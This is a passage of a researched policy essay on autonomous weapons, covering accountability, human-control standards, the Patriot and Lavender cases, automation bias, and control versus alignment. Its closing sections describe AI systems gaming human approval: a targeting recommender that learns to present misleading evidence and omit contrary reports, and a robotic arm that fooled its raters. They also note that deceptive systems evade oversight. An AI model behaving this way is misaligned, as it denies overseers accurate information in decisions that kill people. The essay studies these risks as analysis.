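Simpson and Müller give public authorities the duty to set the tolerance level and test weapons against it, and would blame them for deaths that result from neglecting this duty. Their argument, a leading philosophical defence of these weapons, therefore supports regulation. It also casts doubt on the claim in Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, since designers and officials can be held accountable too.

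Criminal responsibility is harder to establish than moral responsibility. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which a machine cannot have in the legal sense. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, commanders can be guilty of subordinates' crimes that they should have known about. But *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a weapon acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before it does harm. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state responsible instead of an individual. A law specific to weapons could also help by creating duties that apply before any harm occurs. If a treaty forbade searching for targets over a town, an officer who launched such a search would have knowingly broken a rule, regardless of what the weapon then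 hit.

### Whether killing by algorithm offends dignity

Many people would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if the weapon worked perfectly and a general accepted responsibility for every death. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls giving machines that choice a "moral red line". Sparrow wrote in 2007 that an army treats its enemies like vermin when nobody takes responsibility for killing them. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he grants that the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than critics usually allow, but argues that using them fails to show respect for enemy soldiers, or even expresses disrespect.

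*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the paper with the same main title, calls this contrast with ordinary weapons illusory. Nobody considers the individual life of a soldier who dies in an artillery barrage, and few people think that artillery is inherently disrespectful. But the gun crew has at least decided to attack a certain place at a certain time. When a weapon attacks whatever matches a target profile, perhaps nobody has decided that anyone in that place should die. Whether this difference justifies a ban is a moral judgement that better engineering cannot settle.

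The dignity argument supports a narrower rule than a ban on all autonomous weapons, because it doesn't apply to a gun that shoots down missiles. It fits the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people. It also fits the request of the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who wants the ban to cover weapons that target people in practice as well as by design, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*.

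### Accidental escalation

In a 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how an autonomous weapon patrolling a tense border might mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire. If the other side's weapons respond in the same way, the fighting could spread before either government understands what has happened.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, thinks competition would make this worse. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* (2020), he writes that an army wants to be able to predict its own weapons, but an enemy can exploit a weapon that follows simple rules. Armies would therefore favour weapons that react flexibly and fast, which are the hardest for their own officers to predict or interrupt.

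Using machines in place of people can also help calm a crisis. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But the absence of casualties may also make war easier to start. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines makes an offensive war less politically damaging to the government that wages it.

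Aguirre argues that if autonomous weapons save *N* soldiers' lives in a war but raise by *d* the probability of a nuclear war that would kill *M* people, the trade is a bad one whenever *d* × *M* is greater than *N*. If they save 50,000 soldiers and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, an increase of one chance in 20,000 would cancel the benefit. The result depends heavily on *d*, but nobody knows how large it is, and the Iranian case suggests that autonomous weapons could sometimes lower the probability of nuclear war.

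International humanitarian law governs how armies fight, and barely addresses the risk that a weapon complies with every rule on targeting but starts a war by mistake. Anyone who worries mainly about escalation therefore has a reason to want new rules, even if the existing law of war works perfectly.

### Spread to armed groups

Russell (2022) warns that open-source AI and small onboard computers can turn a photography drone into an autonomous weapon, and that once the software exists, there will be no practical way to stop it from spreading. According to Mother Jones, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute says that individuals and criminal groups can already easily buy or build such weapons.

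Aguirre estimated in 2020 that a mass-produced killer drone might cost $100. If half the drones failed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400, and an attack that killed 100,000 people would cost $40 million. A few people could then kill a great many without an army, so Aguirre counts swarms of such drones as weapons of mass destruction.

These figures probably overstate what an armed group could do. Very cheap drones don't fly far, and most people in a city are indoors or could get inside quickly. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human survival. The conditions it lists for even a global catastrophe include drones costing less than a dollar each and defences that lag behind the attackers. An attack far smaller than the one Aguirre describes would still be a disaster.

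Militias don't sign treaties. A commenter under Aguirre's post adds that universities, farm-drone makers and Amazon are developing the same navigation software, and expects organised crime to have these weapons sooner or later. Aguirre replies that there is a huge difference between amateurs' weapons and an open arms race among major powers. This reply is persuasive about mass production, since armed groups often get their best weapons from states. Russell asks for measures to keep anyone from converting civilian products into weapons in very large numbers. Those measures would have to be rules for manufacturers and exporters, which humanitarian law doesn't contain.

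### The view that existing law is enough

The United States told the UN in 2024 that humanitarian law already provides the framework for prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons, and that states should spell out how its rules apply. In 2022 the US, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea had proposed a text on how current law restricts these weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the State Department called that text a foundation and said that negotiating a treaty while states disagreed about the basics was likely to fail. Russia also says that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint.

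A US working paper of November 2026, summarised by Vesti.bg, gives more reasons to prefer non-binding rules. States can adopt and update such rules faster as technology changes, and the rules don't divide countries that ratify a treaty from those that don't. The paper denies that anyone has shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate. It says that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians. This is close to Arkin's argument, but the paper does not call for a moratorium as Arkin does.

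Supporters of a treaty answer that general principles leave too much to each army's interpretation. A duty to take feasible precautions doesn't specify how long a drone may search for targets, or over how large an area. National policy can be vague in the same way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the Pentagon's directive calls for a new review after a substantial update to a weapon's software, but never defines "substantial". This is a serious omission for a model that developers keep retraining.

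The CCW's protocol on landmines contains a good example of a concrete rule. Humanitarian law already prohibited indiscriminate attacks when states revised the protocol in 1996, but they still added numerical limits. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, at least nine in ten must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. This is a tolerance level in Simpson and Müller's sense, and engineers can test for it. The United States joined the protocol, which suggests that it can accept precise, binding rules for a type of weapon.

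A treaty could also add very little. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticized the experts' draft because its prohibitions largely repeated existing law. If states adopted only those prohibitions, the American objection would be mostly right. The American point about speed also needs an answer, because mines change slowly, while a test written for this year's AI models might be useless in two years.

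### The military exemption in general AI law

General laws on AI could have supplied some of the missing detail. The most extensive, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, sets requirements for the accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight of high-risk systems. But Article 2(3) exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private contractors or armies.

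The Act sets standards for software that sorts job applications, but not for software that selects targets for a missile. Its preamble explains that national security remains the responsibility of member states, and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI and lethal force. However, international law has no specific rules on the subject, so neither it nor the Act gives detailed requirements to companies that make targeting software.

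The word "exclusively" narrows the gap somewhat, because the Act still covers an image-recognition system sold to both farmers and armies, or a military system that a police force later adopts. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence. Aguirre observed in 2020 that civilian institutions avoid military questions to make agreement easier. As a result, they have no say over the uses in which governments most want an advantage.

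### Regulating AI instead of autonomy

The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler, Lushenko, Ryan Badman and others supports new rules, but rejects autonomy as the thing to regulate. It would apply extra oversight to any military system that meets two tests:

- The system cannot work without machine learning, and this creates risks such as misidentifying targets or getting worse in unfamiliar surroundings.
- The machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about using lethal force, with or without a person supervising.

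Landmines and the early Harpy fail the first test because their behaviour is simple and predictable. A decision-support system that recommends targets to an officer passes both tests. The paper includes such systems because of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated recommendations, especially when officers are short of time. A law on autonomous weapons would not cover this software, which is probably the best argument for the two tests.

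Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to agree on how to validate these systems, including performance thresholds for changed conditions and continued monitoring after deployment. They propose a standing international forum to keep revising the standards, which would address the American worry about speed. They also want bans on AI control of nuclear launch and on "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers. Finally, they want the law to be clearer about when a data centre, a model or even a researcher becomes a lawful target, since civilian property loses its protection when it makes an effective contribution to military action.

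The plan's weakness is enforcement. The forum would be voluntary, and each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so an army under pressure could judge its weapons too leniently. The plan is modest partly because some of the same researchers think a full ban is hopeless. In slides for their 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that the weapons that states agree to ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently more inhumane or less effective than other weapons.

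### Weapons rules as a precedent for governing AI

Aguirre supports weapons rules mainly because they could help states prepare for more advanced AI. He wrote the 2020 post for people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. These readers often saw autonomous weapons as a distraction. He points out that both problems involve rival states, secrecy and systems that their users cannot fully predict. In both, a country that fears falling behind will neglect safety. Governing AGI would require military powers to cooperate, and Aguirre doubts they could learn to do so quickly. A weapons treaty would slow one arms race and give states practice at agreeing on what people may delegate to machines. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI position on autonomous weapons* likewise calls the issue an early test for avoiding an AI arms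 race.

*Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* drew long objections on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. One commenter saw at least a 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from work on science or commercial services, where a treaty about warfare would have little effect. The same commenter feared that a pointless treaty would use up goodwill needed for later AI regulation, and doubted that anyone could write a workable rule. Requiring a person in the loop might only mean that someone in an office presses "confirm" without understanding the decision. Another commenter wanted to see a specific proposal before any campaign, because bad laws are hard to repeal.

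Aguirre answered that treaties tend to make further treaties easier. He added that armies will have some policy on these weapons with or without a treaty, so a treaty should be compared with that policy, not with an absence of rules. He thinks the ban on biological weapons is the right precedent, and that it left the biotechnology industry better off. Neither side had much evidence about goodwill. The demand for a workable rule was fair, and the ICRC's two bans and the mines protocol partly meet it.

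Other LessWrong users have responded to the bolder claim that refusing to build intelligent killing machines is the first step towards alignment. Several thought limits on such weapons were reasonable or worthwhile but did not accept that they came first. One of them, a moderator, called the argument a reasonable piece of the puzzle, and another user said such limits were not core to alignment. A treaty might save many lives without making any AI system more likely to pursue the aims its developers intend. Some also argued that an AI system able to overpower humanity could obtain its own weapons. A treaty on physical weapons would also be incomplete as a limit on AI's access to weapons. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticises military ethicists for concentrating on physical weapons and paying too little attention to loss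 of control.

In his 2020 argument from precedent, Aguirre called autonomous weapons the easiest possible chance to get military powers to coordinate, because the weapons were unpopular and no strong interest group was pushing for them. States still have no treaty, and companies such as Anduril now sell the weapons. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues for limiting AGI directly, by capping the computing power used to train and run AI systems. If weapons were the easier case, the lack of a treaty is a bad sign for limits on AGI. But weapons may not have been easier, because armies were already using autonomous weapons when the talks began, whereas no government yet depends on a superintelligence. Simpson and Müller observe that it is easier to forgo a future advantage than to give up one you already have.

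## What counts as human control of a weapon

Most proposals for a law on autonomous weapons would require a person to keep some control over the weapon, so their effect depends on what counts as control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the usual phrase, "meaningful human control", to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. The group later wrote that control isn't meaningful if someone presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without any real awareness of the situation.

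States were discussing the phrase at the UN within a year, but they never agreed on a definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take four common elements from earlier reviews of the definitions in use:

- Operators have the training, experience and clear information to make informed decisions about the weapon and its surroundings.
- They can change the weapon's settings, switch it off or stop a particular attack, with enough time to understand what they are seeing first.
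- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that it behaves predictably and reliably.
- People are accountable for it at every stage, from design to retirement.

The list sets no numbers, such as how many seconds are enough or how often a reliable weapon may be wrong, so an army could claim to meet it with very little checking. The UN expert group has since moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is more flexible but no more exact.

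### The American standard

The United States avoids the word "control". Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, notes in an annotated copy from the think tank CNAS (2023) that the 2023 revision kept this wording. A 2018 US government paper explained that "appropriate" is meant to be flexible, because the right amount of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon.

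The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the American standard of "human judgment" requires someone to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon. The weapon can then operate by itself, without manual control or a person in the loop. So the standard can be met entirely before launch, whereas "meaningful human control" usually includes some ability to intervene afterwards.

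Some of the directive's other requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intends, and otherwise break off or get further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and its current status. The Pentagon also reviews new autonomous weapons twice at a senior level, in addition to its normal process for buying weapons:

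1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, examine the design. They verify that it allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target, and that plans for realistic testing exist. Lawyers complete a preliminary review.
2. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief, and the officials look at results. They verify that the weapon worked in realistic tests, that its operators have adequate training, that someone will monitor it in use, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Lawyers then complete a full review.

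The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver.

Many weapons never need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for human operators. The exemption for defensive weapons covers only "materiel" (equipment) targets, so a supervised gun that selected people as targets would still need approval. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

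Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is, whether it has stopped any weapons, or whether it is used at all. The Pentagon declined to discuss it for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Lawfare cites a congressional report that identified no weapon that had gone through the review by 2019.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for 10 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some projects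 were at an early stage, which may partly excuse these answers, but the directive makes monitoring a condition for fielding an autonomous weapon.

The standard may be changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the directive every year after that. The 90 days ended in early September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as being able to monitor what a system does and take corrective action. This definition covers the ability to intervene but not the operator's understanding.

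The Pentagon also approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a future shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop instead of in it. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine a future one.

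### The Red Cross's limits

In its 2021 position, the ICRC tried to make control more concrete by limiting how armies use autonomous weapons. It proposed banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The rest could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, and only in places without civilians. Each use would have limits on its duration, area and number of strikes, so that the user could judge a specific attack. A person would also supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time.

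The limits on time and area compensate for what the weapon cannot understand. A commander who has just watched a valley through a drone's camera knows roughly what a weapon will find there in the next ten minutes, but much less about tomorrow. Shortening the search and shrinking the area therefore make it easier for the commander to predict what the weapon might do. These limits work even for a very simple weapon, and inspectors can measure them, though the ICRC leaves the actual numbers to states.

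| | Meaningful human control (common elements) | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Not always required | Not required | Not required |
| Ability to intervene | Required, with time to understand | Controls to switch functions on and off; no general duty to watch | Required, with supervision |
| Permitted targets | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Military objects, never people |
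| Time and area | No fixed limit | Whatever the commander intends | Restricted by law |
| Predictability | Extensive testing | Testing and senior review, with exemptions | Unpredictable weapons banned |

None of the three would require a person to approve each attack. They differ most on how long and over what area a weapon may operate. The directive leaves those limits to the commander, while the ICRC wants the law to restrict them.

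### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a more general test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted to explain how people could control a machine they weren't steering at the time, so they adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza.

Fischer and Ravizza imagine a learner driving a car with dual controls. She turns right and the instructor does nothing, but he would have forced the car right if she had tried to go anywhere else. She couldn't have made the car go left, but she still guided it, because it turned in response to her own reasons. In their theory, as Liu and Xu summarise it, a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it recognises and responds to reasons, and if that process is the person's own. Santoni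 de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two requirements into conditions for controlling a machine.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. One test is to change a relevant fact and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose a weapon is about to hit a radar and a school bus stops next to it. If the attack would go ahead even though the commander would have wanted it to stop, the system isn't tracking the commander's reasons. Tracking resembles alignment in this respect. The "system" includes the people and procedures around the weapon as well as its software, so a simple weapon can pass the test if its crew uses it only where a school bus could never appear.

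*Tracing* means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others can fairly hold them responsible for its effects. This responds directly to Sparrow's responsibility gap. Naming an officer on a form is not enough, because the officer must also understand the weapon. Tracing also rules out the common arrangement in which nobody understands how the software will behave in a particular battle, even though the engineers understand the software and the commander understands the battle.

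The conditions are harder to write into a treaty than a time limit, because no inspector can list every fact that might matter in an attack, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. But the conditions do help explain why control failed in particular cases, including some where a person was in the loop.

### The Patriot shootdowns

American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew. On 2 April, another shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

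The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several causes. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radar missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types that exist worldwide rather than just those Iraq might use. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, and the Tornado's automatic identification signal had probably failed. Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

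The F/A-18 was lost in a different way. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, after the Tornado incident the army told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, meaning only to prepare for an attack, but the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed to the number of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. With so many flights, even a very small chance of misidentifying an aircraft was likely to kill people eventually.

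The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a person in the loop, who authorised the shot. But tracking failed, because the most important fact, that the aircraft was British, never influenced the decision. Tracing is also doubtful, because the designers didn't know what air traffic over Kuwait would look like, and the crew probably didn't know how broad the battery's criteria for identifying missiles were. A sensible remedy would have been to make one officer responsible for fitting those criteria to this war. Yet under the 2023 directive, a new system like Patriot would probably be exempt from the senior review, because it would be a supervised system that defends bases against fast attacks.

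### Defence guns and loitering munitions

A ship's defence gun leaves people even less time. A missile that flies just above the sea at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so the crew controls the gun mainly by deciding beforehand to switch on its automatic mode. In open water during a missile attack, the gun easily meets the ICRC's limits, because its targets are missiles, its range is short and no civilians are nearby.

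A change in a weapon's surroundings can undo human control. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, as an Iraqi missile approached. The automatic gun on an escorting frigate, the Jarrett, locked on to the chaff and fired, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri. The gun had responded to a fast radar echo as designed. The crew could have prevented the accident by keeping the automatic mode off so close to another ship. Certifying a gun as "under human control" therefore makes little sense without specifying where the crew may use it.

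Duration matters more for loitering munitions. Scharre compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a known or suspected radar. The Harpy can search for about two and a half hours and cover hundreds of kilometres, so whoever launches it may know nothing about the radar it eventually hits. Both weapons recognise radar signals, but the HARM's user comes close to choosing a particular target. The ICRC's limits on time and area capture this difference well.

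The directive's definitions, like the chair of the UN expert group, distinguish between a particular formation that an operator has selected and a general class of targets. A munition that locks on to its target only after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in view when its sensor switches on. That is reasonable for a flight of a few minutes. On a longer flight, the targets can move and other vehicles can take their place, so the same procedures give much weaker control.

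### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army allegedly used in Gaza to pick out suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender gave almost every adult in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. A check of several hundred cases had found it about 90% accurate. It reportedly also marked police officers, militants' relatives and people who had been given a militant's old phone by mistake.

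One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and called himself a "stamp of approval". The army disputes his account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, Lavender was a decision-support system with a person in the loop, not an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 wouldn't cover an American equivalent, because the directive applies only to weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should close this gap by treating target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right.

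Such a review can achieve little, as an illustrative calculation shows. At 20 seconds each, one officer can review 2,160 recommendations in a 12-hour shift. If 10% of them are wrong and the officer catches a quarter of those 216 errors, the officer still wrongly approves 162 people as targets.

If the officer instead had five minutes per target, and the extra time raised the share of errors caught to three quarters, reviewing the same 2,160 recommendations would take 15 officers, and 54 wrong approvals would remain. The catch rates are invented, but the number of officers follows directly from the review time. An army that adopts targeting software to strike faster has a strong reason not to assign the extra officers.

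More time would not help if the officer lacked the right information. Confirming that a target is male cannot reveal that a militant gave his phone to a cousin. For the review to satisfy the tracking condition, the officer would need to see why the software flagged this person and have other evidence to compare with it.

### Experiments on automation bias

The reviewer's ability to catch errors also depends on automation bias. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main objections to military decision-support systems, along with a bias towards taking action and the influence of how the software frames a choice. Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly outside the armed forces.

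In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer aid, which was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

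Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a targeting decision. More than 500 people briefly saw aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of them had been labelled and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their minds. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed most of their decisions, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is chance. Their deference wasn't foolish, since they had good reason to doubt their memories and nobody had told them that the robot's opinions were random. But officers who cannot inspect the basis for a recommendation are in a similar position.

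The largest military-themed study is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, first alone and then with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested, and recorded when participants switched their answers.

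People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias. This bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the AI system also affected how much people relied on it.

This is a problem for armies that hope a short course will be enough, because a little training might make a wary officer overconfident. The study cannot confirm that it would, because it compared people who already differed in what they knew, and they were members of the public with no lives at stake. But it does suggest that "trained operators" is too vague a requirement. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the GAO found the Pentagon office responsible for this kind of education had filled only three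 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

Automation bias doesn't appear in every study. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with more than 1,300 civil servants, and found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. So deference to a machine may partly be ordinary deference to advice. That wouldn't make a 20-second review any safer, and replacing the software with a human analyst might not either.

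### Replacing control with command

If people supervise fast machines badly, one response is to stop relying on supervision. Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They think control implies close management of each machine, which wastes the advantages of autonomy and fails when an enemy jams the radio link.

The proposal is modeled on mission command, which many Western armies trace to nineteenth-century Prussia. A commander explains the purpose of an operation, the desired result and the acceptable risk, then lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result. Under the proposal, a machine could be one of those subordinates and act by itself within the commander's intent. An earlier version by the researcher Kate Devitt was based on medical advance directives, in which patients state what treatment they would accept if they became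 unable to speak. A commander could similarly state in advance what a machine may do in various situations.

The proposal describes a ship's gun more accurately than "control" does, since the crew makes its important decisions before the missile arrives. It also fits weapons that must operate without a radio link. But mission command works because officers and subordinates know each other, share training and can trust one another. The paper compares the principles of mission command with what machines can do, and gives mutual trust a "No" and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative a "Yes and No". A human lieutenant can also recognise a confusing order and ask about it, or refuse an order to carry out a massacre.

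Hepworth and colleagues reject the idea of a responsibility gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. That is true, but the tracing condition also requires someone in the chain to have understood what the system would do. The Patriot incidents involved designers, trainers, commanders and crews, yet it is still hard to find anyone among them who understood how the system would behave in that airspace.

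The word "command" could also make it easier to stop monitoring a weapon that someone could still stop. When a link to the weapon is available, the inconvenience of monitoring is not a good enough reason to give up the ability to intervene. Without a link, the commander has to decide before launch what the weapon may attack, where it may search and when it must stop. The ICRC wants the law to limit these choices.

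## How controlling a weapon differs from aligning an AI system

People control a weapon from outside the system by making decisions about particular uses of force, such as setting the search area, approving a strike or calling it off. Limiting the search area doesn't change what the weapon's software is looking for. Alignment concerns the system's goals, which affect everything it does, including strikes that nobody reviews.

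Control and alignment also fail in different ways. Control requires a person's attention at every use, so it weakens as each officer supervises more weapons, but a careless officer endangers people in just one area. Alignment work happens mostly before a system enters service, and every copy of the software then has the same aims, so a flaw in those aims is present wherever the army uses the weapon.

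### Four combinations of control and alignment

Imagine a drone that an army uses to destroy enemy artillery. In the best case, it is both aligned and under control. It attacks only enemy artillery, turns away from anything it can't identify, and sends live video to an officer who has time to stop each attack. If a family takes shelter beside a gun, either the software or the officer can call off the attack.

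Now suppose the enemy jams the radio link. The drone is still aligned, but nobody controls it. If the two governments agree to a ceasefire an hour after launch, it will go on destroying guns because its commander's order to stop cannot reach it. Engineers could program it to fly home whenever it loses the link, but then any enemy with a jammer could defeat it.

A misaligned drone can be fairly safe under good control. Suppose its software learned from the training images to attack any long tube under netting, and the drone targets a farmer's irrigation pipes. An officer with a working link to the drone sees the pipes and calls off the attack. Nobody is hurt, and the army has discovered the fault. But the officer must catch every such error, so the army gains little from the drone's autonomy.

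When the link is jammed, the misaligned drone destroys the pipes and kills whoever is repairing them. An overworked officer is almost as bad as a jammed link. If one officer supervises 200 of these drones and each needs a decision every ten minutes, the officer has three seconds per decision.

People who would rather limit what AI controls than align it rely on the third case, which works only if the people in control can tell when something is wrong.

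### What a human check catches and misses

An officer watching live video can catch the error about the pipes because it is visible on the screen. This check is much weaker when the system being checked also chooses what the officer sees.

Suppose developers train a system to recommend targets by rewarding it whenever an officer approves a proposal. They want it to find real targets, but it can also earn rewards by making weak evidence look strong. It might put an intercepted phone call at the top of the page, choose the one photograph without children in it, and leave out a report that the building has new tenants. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever behavior gets approval.

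CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on alignment in national security, describes a laboratory experiment in which researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using ratings from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. Human approval caused this failure rather than preventing it, because the ratings rewarded the arm for appearing to grasp the object.

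Automation bias makes such failures harder to catch, but even a sceptical officer can't assess a report they never see. The officer needs a source of information that the recommending system doesn't control, such as the original video or a second system. CNAS suggests that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers so they can use one model to check another.

The person who approves a system's actions also sees only what the system proposes. If software that sorts radar warnings puts a real attack near the bottom of a long list, that person gets no proposal to approve or reject.

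Some harms don't show up in any single decision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that checking each action of an AI agent defeats the purpose of using one, while reviewing its actions in bulk can come too late, because the harmful pattern may be clear only afterwards. A military example might be an agent that plans strikes along a border. Each strike could be lawful and sensible by itself, yet a week of them could convince the other side that an invasion has begun.

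*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) argues from cases of misaligned AI that people must keep oversight of AI systems, including weapons. This follows for errors that an overseer can see. But the paper also counts deception as misaligned behaviour, and overseers are least able to check a system that deceives them.

### Where control and alignment meet

The tracking condition requires a weapon and the people and procedures around it to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Kozlovski (2025) writes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that tracking can be understood as a form of the alignment problem. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical control engineering, which concentrates on the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking is about whether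 the machine's behaviour is aligned with the controller's reasons and goals.

The two fields use the same kind of example. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. Alignment researchers would describe this as a system that learned something other than what its developers intended.

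Tracking is not quite the same as alignment, because a careful crew can meet the tracking condition with a crude weapon. The reasons a system tracks can also be those of legislators or designers rather than the user. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. An AI system aligned with a bad user can also pursue bad goals.

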